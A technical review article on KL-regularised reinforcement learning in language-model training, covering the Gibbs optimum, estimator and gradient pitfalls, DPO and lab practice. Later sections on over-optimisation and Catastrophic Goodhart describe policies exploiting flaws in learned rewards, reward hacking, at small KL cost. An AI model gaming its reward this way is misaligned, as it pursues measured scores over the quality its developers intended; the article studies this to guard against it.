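# KL regularisation in reinforcement learning and alignment: its statistical benefits and why they were understudied

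## The KL-regularised objective and how learning is measured

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward for each action, and shifts towards actions that earn high rewards. KL regularisation subtracts a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows as the program's behaviour moves away from a fixed reference behaviour. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers of language models use the penalty in the stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and the reference is usually the model before that stage.

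Practitioners adopted the penalty mainly to keep a model's output fluent and its behaviour within the range where the reward can be trusted. Theorists were slower to notice that a learner that aims at the penalised score can also need far less data to come close to the best achievable score. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) dates the first proof of this statistical benefit to 2023, and most of the results are more recent.

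### Policies, rewards and the penalty

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy where the situation is a prompt x, the action is a whole response a, and π(a|x) is the probability that the model writes a after x. A reward function r(x, a) scores the response. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected reward, E[r], averaged over prompts and the policy's responses.

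Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising expected reward alone puts all the probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. More exploration or a better reward would not help. Even if r captured human preferences perfectly, a model that could produce only one text would be a poor language model. They concede that for translation or summarisation one might care only about the best output for each input, but they reply that a model with a full distribution can also express uncertainty, and that its single most likely output is often poor anyway.

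The penalty removes this collapse. For two policies on the same prompt, the KL divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_a π(a) · log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ),

the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, taken over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if π gives any probability to a response that the reference policy π_ref never produces. The order of the arguments matters. Suppose a policy always gives one answer, to which the reference gives probability 0.05. Its divergence from the reference is log 20, about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swap the two and the divergence is infinite, because the reference sometimes gives answers that the policy never does. Language-model training uses the version that averages under the learned policy, known as reverse KL.

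The penalised objective is then

J(π) = E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where β, the regularisation strength, sets how much reward must be on offer to justify a given departure from the reference. β carries the units of the reward, so a value such as 0.1 means little until one knows the scale of r: doubling every reward and doubling β leaves the best policy where it was. Much of the theoretical literature writes η for 1/β, so that a large η means a weak penalty.

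### The policy that maximises it

The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes three lines. Fix a prompt and define the Gibbs policy

π_β(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z, with Z = E_ref[exp(r/β)],

where E_ref averages over responses from the reference policy and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(a) = β·log(π_β(a)/π_ref(a)) + β·log Z. Put this into J(π) and the reference probabilities cancel:

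J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_β).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only at π = π_β. So the Gibbs policy is the unique maximiser, and the maximum value is β·log E_ref[exp(r/β)]. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on black-box agents, gives the same argument for whole trajectories. The last line of the derivation also shows that any other policy π falls short of the maximum by exactly β·KL(π‖π_β), and the faster learning rates are derived from that expression.

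For any two responses a and b, the odds of a over b under the Gibbs policy are the reference odds multiplied by exp((r(a) − r(b))/β), so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy. The policy approaches the reference as β grows and concentrates on the highest-reward responses as β shrinks towards zero. With bounded rewards, the policy can produce exactly the responses that the reference can.

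Take three possible answers to one prompt. The reference policy strongly favours the worst of them.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.084 |
| C | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.912 |

At β = 0.5, the factors exp(r/β) are 1.49, 3.32 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 1.04, 0.83 and 0.37, which sum to Z = 2.24. Dividing these products by Z gives the fourth column. The optimal value is 0.5 × log 2.24, or about 0.40, which is an expected reward of 0.48 minus a penalty of 0.08. The reference policy scores 0.34. Always giving answer C gets the full reward of 1.0 but has a penalty of 0.5 × 3.0, so it scores about −0.50, which is much worse than keeping the reference policy.

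At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives answer C nine times in ten, has an expected reward of 0.96, and scores 0.71 after the penalty. Always giving C now scores 0.70, so the collapsed policy is almost as good as the best one. The reference policy still scores 0.34.

Z can be computed by hand for three answers, but a language model has too many possible responses to list, so the formula describes the target without providing a way to reach it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, checked how close training came to the optimum. For a small version of the GPT-2 language model and a known reward, they estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, their learned policies still fell well short of it, though longer training closed most of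 the gap. For policies far from the reference, the estimate required too much computation to be practical.

### Where the reward comes from

Nobody can write down r for most of what people want from a language model, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) estimates it from human choices. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI drew four responses to each prompt from the reference model and asked people to pick the best. They then fitted a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the responses people were more likely to pick. With two responses instead of four, their formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers a to b with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))), a logistic function of the reward difference. For answers C and A above, with rewards 1.0 and 0.2, that probability is 0.69, so about three people in ten would still choose the worse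 answer. Real comparisons are also noisy. On four-way choices, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. Finally, they trained the policy by reinforcement learning on the reward model's score minus β·log(π/π_ref), and the average of this difference is J. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of the model's writing, and they used 60,000 for summarisation.

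Comparisons determine a reward only up to an additive constant for each prompt. The constant doesn't affect the Gibbs policy, which depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Developers of reasoning models often reward correct responses directly instead of using comparisons. The penalised objective has the same form for both kinds of reward.

### Older than language models

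Control theorists used this objective long before anyone applied it to text. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), Todorov studied a random process that drifts between states and a controller that can change the transition probabilities at a cost, equal to the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled transitions. Control problems of this kind rarely have closed-form solutions, but Todorov derived one for this problem using a Lagrange multiplier. The best transition probabilities are the uncontrolled ones times the exponential of minus the future cost, normalised. This is the Gibbs policy with a state's value in place of a reward.

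Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived a similar formula by starting from behaviour and inferring the reward. They used 100,000 miles of GPS traces to infer what taxi drivers in Pittsburgh cared about. Many distributions over routes fit such data, so they chose the one with the most entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond what the data require. A route's probability under this distribution is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The Gibbs formula reduces to theirs when the reference gives every route the same probability.

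Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, then recast Todorov's problems as minimising a KL divergence, so that algorithms for probabilistic inference could compute good controls. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the textbook version and traces the idea to Rudolf Kalman's work of 1960. Levine attaches to each step a yes-or-no variable meaning "this step was optimal", which is true with probability exp(r), where r is the step's reward. He then assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions were probably taken. The resulting distribution weights each trajectory by the exponential of its total reward.

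Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) extended the KL penalty to generated sequences in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a network on existing melodies, froze a copy as the reference, and used reinforcement learning to teach the original network rules of music theory while preserving what it had learned from data. They used the same method to generate strings that describe drug-like molecules. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to chat models in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, with rewards based on signals such as the sentiment of people's replies and the length of the conversation. Both papers divide the reward by a constant c instead of multiplying the penalty by β, which is equivalent when c = β. Ziegler and colleagues cite both as the basis for their KL term.

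### The optimum as a posterior

Korbak and colleagues applied the inference interpretation to RLHF. In Bayes' rule, multiplying a prior distribution by the likelihood of some evidence and normalising gives a posterior. The Gibbs policy π_β is a posterior in this sense, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. In their example, r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so with β = 1 the Gibbs policy is the reference model conditioned on its output being inoffensive. Up to the factor β, the objective J is a lower bound on log Z, the log-probability of the evidence, so maximising J is a form of variational inference.

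Under this interpretation, β sets the strength of the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty makes the update modest, while no penalty means treating the evidence as absolute truth. In the three-answer example, the reward gap between C and A multiplies the odds of C over A by about 5 at β = 0.5 and by about 3,000 at β = 0.1.

Viewing the objective as Bayesian inference separates two ways training can go wrong. The target π_β may be bad, because the reward is wrong or β is badly chosen, or training may fail to reach a good target. This view also covers other methods, such as discarding unacceptable outputs and sampling again, which draws from a posterior without any training. Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for the task. They observe that reward maximisation degenerates without the KL penalty,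 whereas methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work about as well as KL-penalised reinforcement learning.

That last argument is weaker than the algebra. The two descriptions share the same objective and optimum, so we could not distinguish them by training on J. The likelihood is also assumed. Human comparisons do not establish that exp(r/β) is the probability of any event, or which β would make it one. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little help in choosing settings such as β, and that it does not explain why expected reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

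The match with Bayes' rule needs another qualification when the environment responds randomly to actions. Levine shows that conditioning exactly on success then produces a policy that relies on good luck, because the conditioning changes the environment's probabilities as well as the policy's. The usual remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and fit only the policy. The problem doesn't arise when a language model writes a single response, because each new word is added to the text so far with no further randomness.

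### Settings, regret and rates

The amount of data needed to approach π_β depends on the kind of problem. The simplest is the contextual bandit, a one-step decision in which the learner sees a context, chooses an action and observes a noisy reward. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) treats RLHF as a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context and the response as the action. In a Markov decision process (MDP), actions also affect later states, as in a long conversation or a task with many steps, and the KL penalty applies at every step. In a game, several learners act at once, and each one's reward depends on what the others do.

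The source of the data matters as much. An online learner chooses its own actions and observes the results, whereas an offline learner gets a fixed dataset it cannot add to. Ziegler and colleagues collected human judgments both ways and found that the two worked equally well for writing style. Online collection worked better for summaries, though it required more complicated software and made quality control weaker. Jaques and colleagues, who trained their chat models offline, warn that a learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value drifts towards actions with little data, where estimates are noisiest. An offline learner cannot try those actions to correct its estimates.

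Theorists measure progress by suboptimality, the gap J(π_β) − J(π) between the best achievable value and the value of the policy in hand. Sample complexity is the number of observations a learner needs to find a policy with suboptimality at most ε. Regret adds up the suboptimality of every policy the learner plays over T rounds:

Regret(T) = Σ_t [ J(π_β) − J(π_t) ].

Regret therefore counts the cost of experiments along the way, which sample complexity ignores so long as the final policy is good.

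In ordinary reinforcement learning, the data needed grow as 1/ε² and worst-case regret grows as √T. This is the slow rate. It arises because the average of n noisy observations errs by about 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times the data. At the fast rate, the data needed grow only as 1/ε, or regret only as a power of log T. If 1,000 labelled responses were enough to reach ε = 0.1, reaching ε = 0.01 would take 10,000 at the fast rate and 100,000 at the slow rate. When a run grows from ten thousand rounds to a million, √T rises tenfold and log T rises by 50%.

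Rates in ε leave out constant factors, and here the constant depends on β. For the penalised objective, the bandit guarantee of Zhao and colleagues grows as 1/(βε), so the bound on the number of samples is large when the penalty is weak. It is smaller than 1/ε² only when ε is smaller than β. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) proves a matching threshold for MDPs in which the learner can query a simulator at will. The number of samples needed for the penalised objective grows as 1/ε when ε is below β and as 1/ε² when it is above.

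The fast rate also holds only for the penalised objective. In the three-answer example with β = 0.5, the Gibbs policy has zero suboptimality on that objective, but its expected reward is 0.48, while the best possible is 1.0. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on J may have high ordinary regret. They also note that earlier analyses of KL-penalised algorithms measured plain expected reward and so remained subject to the 1/ε² lower bound.

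## The penalty in language-model training: how it is applied and what it protects

A language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so developers estimate the penalised objective from a batch of sampled responses. For each one, they have a reward and the probabilities that the current policy and the reference policy assign to every token (a word or piece of a word). The log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens, so estimating the KL divergence takes one extra pass through the reference model. Developers use this estimate in different ways, and some popular choices do not penalise the quantity they appear to penalise.

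### In the reward or in the loss

Ziegler and colleagues subtracted the KL penalty from the reward. Later RLHF systems did the same and trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much one update can gain by changing a response's probability. PPO measures that change relative to the policy that generated the current batch, so only the KL penalty limits how far the model drifts from the original reference over many batches.

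In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which adds the KL penalty directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, instead of to the reward (Nathan Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one by how far its reward lies from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Shao, Wang and colleagues, who proposed the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), put the penalty in the loss to avoid complicating the calculation of these scores. DeepSeek later used GRPO for the reasoning model that it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

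Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards also makes the effective strength of the KL penalty vary between prompts. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 on a prompt the model solves half the time and about 0.1 on one it solves 1% of the time. Relative to the raw reward, the same β therefore gives a penalty about one-fifth as strong on the harder prompt.

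### Three estimators

Write ℓ for log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), where the policy π has just sampled the response a. The average of ℓ is the KL divergence by definition, so ℓ itself is the obvious estimator. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that became the standard reference, explained how to get a less noisy one. Practitioners call the three options k1, k2 and k3:

k1 = ℓ,  k2 = ℓ²/2,  k3 = ℓ + e^(−ℓ) − 1.

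The extra term in k3 equals π_ref(a)/π(a) − 1. Its average under π is zero, so k3 still has the right average. It also tends to move in the opposite direction to ℓ, which cancels much of the noise. The table shows this for the earlier example with answers A, B and C, using the optimal policy at β = 0.5, whose true divergence from the reference is 0.15.

| Estimator | If the sample is A (probability 0.47) | If B (0.37) | If C (0.16) | Average |
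|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.41 | 0.39 | 1.19 | 0.15 |
| k2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| k3 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The k1 estimate of the KL divergence is negative nearly half the time, although the divergence itself cannot be negative. Its standard deviation is 0.59, about four times the true value, compared with 0.15 for k3. The k2 values are always positive, but their average is wrong. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, criticise k1 for the same reasons and reduce its noise with Rao–Blackwellisation, a standard statistical technique that replaces part of the sampling with an exact average.

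### A good estimate with the wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the penalty, meaning how the penalty changes as the model's parameters change. The policy affects KL(π‖π_ref) through the log-ratio and also through which responses it samples. The full gradient is

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ ℓ · ∇log π(a) ],

and all of it comes from the sampling. The part that comes from the log-ratio is E_π[∇log π(a)], which is zero because probabilities always sum to one. Automatic differentiation, which computes gradients in practice, takes the sampled responses as given and misses the sampling part altogether.

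Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derived the gradient that results from putting each estimator in the loss and differentiating it. With k1, the average gradient is zero, so the term adds noise but no penalty. With k2, differentiating ℓ²/2 gives ℓ·∇log π, so the gradient is correct even though the value is not. With k3, the version in GRPO, the result is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence with its arguments swapped. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) contains the same derivations. Tang and Munos found these errors in widely used open-source training libraries and published pseudocode, and they call them bugs rather than design choices.

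The swapped penalty has a different optimal policy, π(a) = β·π_ref(a)/(λ − r(a)), where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. At β = 0.5, this policy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.26 and 0.34, while the Gibbs policy gives 0.47, 0.37 and 0.16, so the best answer is about twice as likely as under the Gibbs policy. At β = 0.1, the error is larger and affects the worst answer, which gets a probability of 0.09 instead of 0.004. Guarantees about the Gibbs policy therefore do not strictly cover a model trained with k3 in the loss.

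When a model generates text, each token affects which tokens it writes later, and so affects the later penalties. A loss that sums a separate penalty for each token leaves out this effect, so even with the right estimator it gives only part of the gradient.

When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at the same KL divergence. They suggest this is because the two directions of KL are nearly equal while the policy stays close to the reference. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, where the two models start far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but k3 made little progress.

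*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics with β from 0.05 to 1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, training was often unstable, although in theory this should have been the same as having no penalty. The other two combinations were stable, and the better of them was k1 in the reward, the only one of the four with an unbiased gradient. Its average relative gain over k3 in the loss at β = 0.05 was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology for Qwen. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences, so the size of the benefit on unfamiliar tasks depends on the model.

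In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek corrected its k3 estimator by multiplying it by the ratio of the current policy's probability for each token to that of the older policy that generated the batch. With this ratio, the differentiated expression includes the policy's effect on sampling, so the gradient for each token is correct. DeepSeek was mainly concerned about tokens that the current policy had made far less likely than the reference does. If the reference gives a token probability 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.0001, the uncorrected k3 loss raises the token's probability with a weight of about 1,000, whereas the correct weight is log 1,000, or about 6.9. DeepSeek found that such updates made training noisy and degraded the model's output.

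### DPO: the penalty inside a supervised loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids reinforcement learning and still aims at the Gibbs policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put the Gibbs policy's formula for the reward, r(a) = β·log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + β·log Z, into the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, so the term with Z cancels. For a pair in which people preferred a to b, the loss is

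−log σ( β·log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − β·log(π(b)/π_ref(b)) ),

where σ is the logistic function. Minimising it over a dataset of comparisons is ordinary supervised learning, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. In the example at β = 0.5, the log-ratio is 1.19 for C and −0.41 for A. Half the difference is 0.8, exactly the gap between their rewards.

The equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes that Bradley–Terry describes the comparisons, that the policy class contains the optimum, and that the data suffice to identify it. With few data, the penalty can lose its effect. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Guo and colleagues (2023) consider two responses, a and b, where every annotator preferred a. The DPO loss keeps falling as the log-ratio difference grows without limit, so the best-fitting policy gives b zero probability,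 whatever the value of the penalty coefficient β. A single comparison is enough, since it is always unanimous. In standard RLHF, the reward model usually underfits such a pair and assigns a finite reward difference, so β still limits how far the policy moves from the reference.

### Who keeps the penalty

RLHF systems for chat generally kept the penalty. Reasoning models, which learn from automatically checked answers in mathematics and code, divided the field.

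DeepSeek-R1 kept the KL penalty at β = 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. The related model R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 such periods. A coefficient that small is unlikely to be meant to shape the final policy. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the Gibbs policy at β = 0.001 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^1000, so it is effectively the reference model with its wrong answers removed. At this strength, the penalty can only restrain how the policy moves during training.

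Two months later, ByteDance and Tsinghua University removed the KL penalty in *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied training recipe. They argued that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning long chains of reasoning must move far from its starting point. Their system scored 50 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, against 30 for plain GRPO. But they attribute the gain, step by step, to five other changes and do not measure the effect of removing the penalty.

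Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), who proposed the variant Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give a better argument for dropping the penalty. A learned reward model is reliable only near the text it was trained on, which is a reason to keep the policy close to the reference, but a rule that checks the final answer stays valid however far the policy moves. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model uses. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because the policy and the reference model would not both fit on the two H100 processors available.

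Other developers later removed the penalty too. Xiaomi trained *MiMo* (2025) without it and found that training stayed stable. The Allen Institute for AI did the same with *Olmo 3* (2025), calling the removal common practice, and saw neither instability nor over-optimisation.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues for keeping the KL penalty because its starting model could already write coherent reasoning and was therefore worth staying near. It also reports that a KL penalty preserved variety in the output better than DAPO's techniques did. As training went on, though, the penalty came to dominate the loss and updates shrank, so the researchers periodically reset the reference to a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser.

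DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject, and DeepSeek reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained specialist models with GRPO at similar settings, then replaced the final round of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation. The final model writes responses and learns to minimise a weighted sum of its reverse KL divergences from more than ten specialists. KL is now the whole objective rather than a penalty added to another objective. Tang and Munos found that the wrong gradient does the most harm in this setting. DeepSeek computes the divergence over the full vocabulary at each token because estimates from single sampled tokens were too noisy.

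### Why a moving reference helps

Resetting the reference to the current policy loosens the penalty. If training reached the Gibbs policy before each reset, then after i rounds the policy would be proportional to π_ref·exp(i·r/β), where π_ref is the original reference. A single round with that reference and penalty strength β/i would give the same policy, but resetting reaches it through a series of intermediate policies.

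Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, can need a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε to come within ε of the best reward. Their example has one prompt, the reference model gives the best response at least one time in six, and success is measured by expected reward without the penalty. During training, the reward climbs steadily while the probability of the best response collapses. This happens because REINFORCE updates each response in proportion to its current probability, so common, fairly good responses can gain probability at the expense of a better one.

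This collapse can happen even with exact gradients, and a KL penalty to the original model does not prevent it at any β. A policy can come within ε of the best reward only if β is of order ε or smaller, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back only after the best response has become exponentially rare. Resetting the reference between rounds allows each round to use a strong penalty and still leave room for later progress. For policies built on fixed pretrained features, Huang and colleagues show that the data and gradient steps needed with resets depend on how often the original model finds the best response. Their analysis covers stylised versions of PPO, GRPO and the method behind the Kimi models. The negative result is a worst case on a constructed problem, so it proves that collapse can happen but does not show how often it does. *EMA Policy Gradient* updates the reference more smoothly,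 using a moving average of recent policies.

A penalty can also stabilise training when responses come from a copy of the policy that is several updates old, as they often do in large systems. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates and β = 0.005. Training was unstable without the penalty and stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that, without a KL term, GRPO's error rose during training when the reward came only at the end of a sequence, so its GRPO baseline uses a KL penalty with β = 0.04. Those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty measured divergence from the policy that had generated the batch. The result therefore supports using the penalty to limit large updates, but does not show that it protects anything learned in pretraining.

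### Over-optimisation of a learned reward

A policy that maximises an imperfect reward eventually finds responses that score well because of flaws in the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy models on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the policies' gold scores.

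The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of KL(π‖π_ref), the gold score under reinforcement learning followed a·d − b·d·log d. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the policy could move further from the reference before the gold score fell. Distance from the reference is therefore a useful warning signal, but this does not establish that a penalty helps. When Gao and colleagues varied β, the gold score at a given distance did not improve. A stronger penalty only stopped training earlier on the same curve, much like stopping it by hand. They cautioned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

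Newer evidence suggests that the choice of reference matters more than the value of β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares reference resets with two alternatives, a fixed β and a schedule that lowers β to β/i in round i. The resets performed best, followed by the schedule and then the fixed β, even though the resets and the schedule have the same optimum in every round, as the formula above shows. The proposed explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near responses where the reward model was found to be accurate in the previous round, while a falling β lets the policy move away from them in any direction.

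DeepSeek's experience also suggests that a small fixed penalty is not enough by itself to prevent reward hacking. R1's second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and the company used rewards based on learned preferences only in the last 400, because using them for longer risked reward hacking. Reports that removing the penalty is harmless, such as Olmo 3's, are poor evidence about training on human preferences, because they come mostly from training on checkable answers, where the reward has less error to exploit.

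### Forgetting

Fine-tuning a model on one task can damage its existing abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared this damage under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, trained a robot-control model to pick and place objects, and then tested the models' older skills. When both methods reached the same score on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten less.

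The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task's prompts. A curve based on that divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment, regardless of training method, and 71% for the language model. The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning only reweights responses the model already gives, so among the many policies that solve a task it tends to find one close to the original model, while supervised learning moves the model towards whatever answers the dataset contains. As a test, a model in the small experiment was trained on a supervised dataset built to solve the task with the least possible divergence, and it forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning.

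The reinforcement learning in this study used no KL penalty, yet the policy stayed close to the original model. The study also averaged the divergence under the original model, whereas the usual penalty averages it under the policy being trained. The results support keeping the distance small but leave open whether an explicit penalty adds much when the data come from the policy itself. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, raising β lowered Qwen's scores on the science questions as well as on mathematics, which does not suggest that a heavy penalty protects other skills. This test is indirect, because the science questions may reward better reasoning more than they detect forgetting.

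### Diversity

The penalty prevents the total collapse onto one response that pure reward maximisation allows. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, at commonly used settings, the optimal policy under the penalty still has little variety. Their argument rests on the Gibbs policy, which multiplies the reference odds of a over b by exp((r(a) − r(b))/β). If two answers have equal rewards, their reference odds don't change. A correct answer that the reference gives one-fifth as often as another stays one-fifth as likely at every β, so training never favours a rare correct answer over a common one with the same reward. If the rewards differ even slightly, a small β magnifies the difference. At β = 0.001, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e^10, about 22,000. Answers with different rewards share the probability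 at all evenly only in a narrow range of β.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the loss of variety depends more on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities than on the direction of the KL divergence. Many practitioners attribute it to reverse KL, which has a reputation for settling on one mode of a distribution, and expect forward KL to cover them all. GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Their method evens out the rewards of responses above a quality threshold and adds a bonus of β·log(1/π_ref(a)), up to a constant. The bonus cancels the differences in reference probability, so the optimal policy gives all of those responses the same probability. In experiments on language models and molecule-generating models, the method increased variety without lowering quality.

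This is consistent with NVIDIA's finding that the penalty sustains variety, because the two claims use different baselines. When every correct answer earns exactly 1, any mixture of correct answers maximises the plain reward, so training without the penalty may drift to a single answer. The penalised optimum keeps the correct answers in the reference model's proportions, which is better than drifting to one answer but worse than covering them all evenly. This advantage depends on exact ties in the reward, which almost never occur when a learned reward model assigns the scores. Other methods can also maintain variety. DAPO kept responses varied by letting the probability of unlikely tokens rise further in each update, which raised its AIME score from 36 to 38.

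### When the reward is badly wrong

Staying close to the reference does not protect against some errors in the reward, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose the measured reward is true quality plus an error that is independent of quality and heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous values are rare but not exponentially rare. Then some policies have arbitrarily high measured reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference, but are no better than the reference.

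Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The reference then produces a response with an error above one million once in 10¹⁸ samples. Suppose also that a policy behaves like the reference 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise gives one of these responses. Its average reward rises by at least 1,000, but its KL divergence is only about 0.001 × log(10¹⁵), or 0.03 nats, so the penalty is trivial at any ordinary β. True quality is unchanged, because responses with enormous errors are no better than average. The penalty fails to prevent this because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how rare a response is under the reference, and with heavy tails the reward grows much faster than that logarithm.

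The same strategy fails when errors follow a normal distribution. Giving a response a million standard deviations out just one time in 1,000 would add about 500 million nats to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the optimal policy does reach high true quality as the penalty weakens. They searched for high-scoring text in several open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, so heavy tails are an unlikely explanation for the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. They are concerned about future sources of reward. Their heavy-tailed theorem also requires an unbounded reward. Clipping the reward removes the infinite case, but a high ceiling still leaves plenty to exploit. The light-tailed result relies on the strong assumption of independence, and light tails don't guarantee high quality if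 the errors are largest on particular kinds of bad response.

A different divergence charges more for rare responses. The chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½·E_ref[ (π(a)/π_ref(a) − 1)² ],

grows with the square of the probability ratio, not its logarithm. For the freak-response policy above it is about 5 × 10¹¹, against 0.03 for KL. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the amount by which a policy can inflate its average error is at most the square root of 2χ² times the variance of the error under the reference. A small chi-squared divergence therefore limits the damage from any error with finite variance, heavy-tailed or not.

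*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues for the chi-squared divergence in the ordinary problem of learning from a limited set of comparisons. A reward estimate is least reliable on responses that are rare in the data, and KL penalises a policy too little for moving onto them. The paper's method, χPO, replaces log z in DPO with z + log z, where z = π(a)/π_ref(a). Making a response 1,000 times likelier relative to the reference requires an estimated reward advantage of 6.9β under DPO and about 1,006β under χPO. The method keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can push probabilities to exactly zero, and DPO could then no longer write the reward in terms of the policy.

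The guarantee for χPO bounds the error in unpenalised reward, which shrinks at the slow rate of 1/√n with n comparisons. The bound depends on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match, rather than every policy the learner might consider. It assumes that the policy class can represent the optimum of the mixed penalty and that the reward is bounded. In a summarisation experiment, χPO lost less quality than DPO as training continued over the same data.

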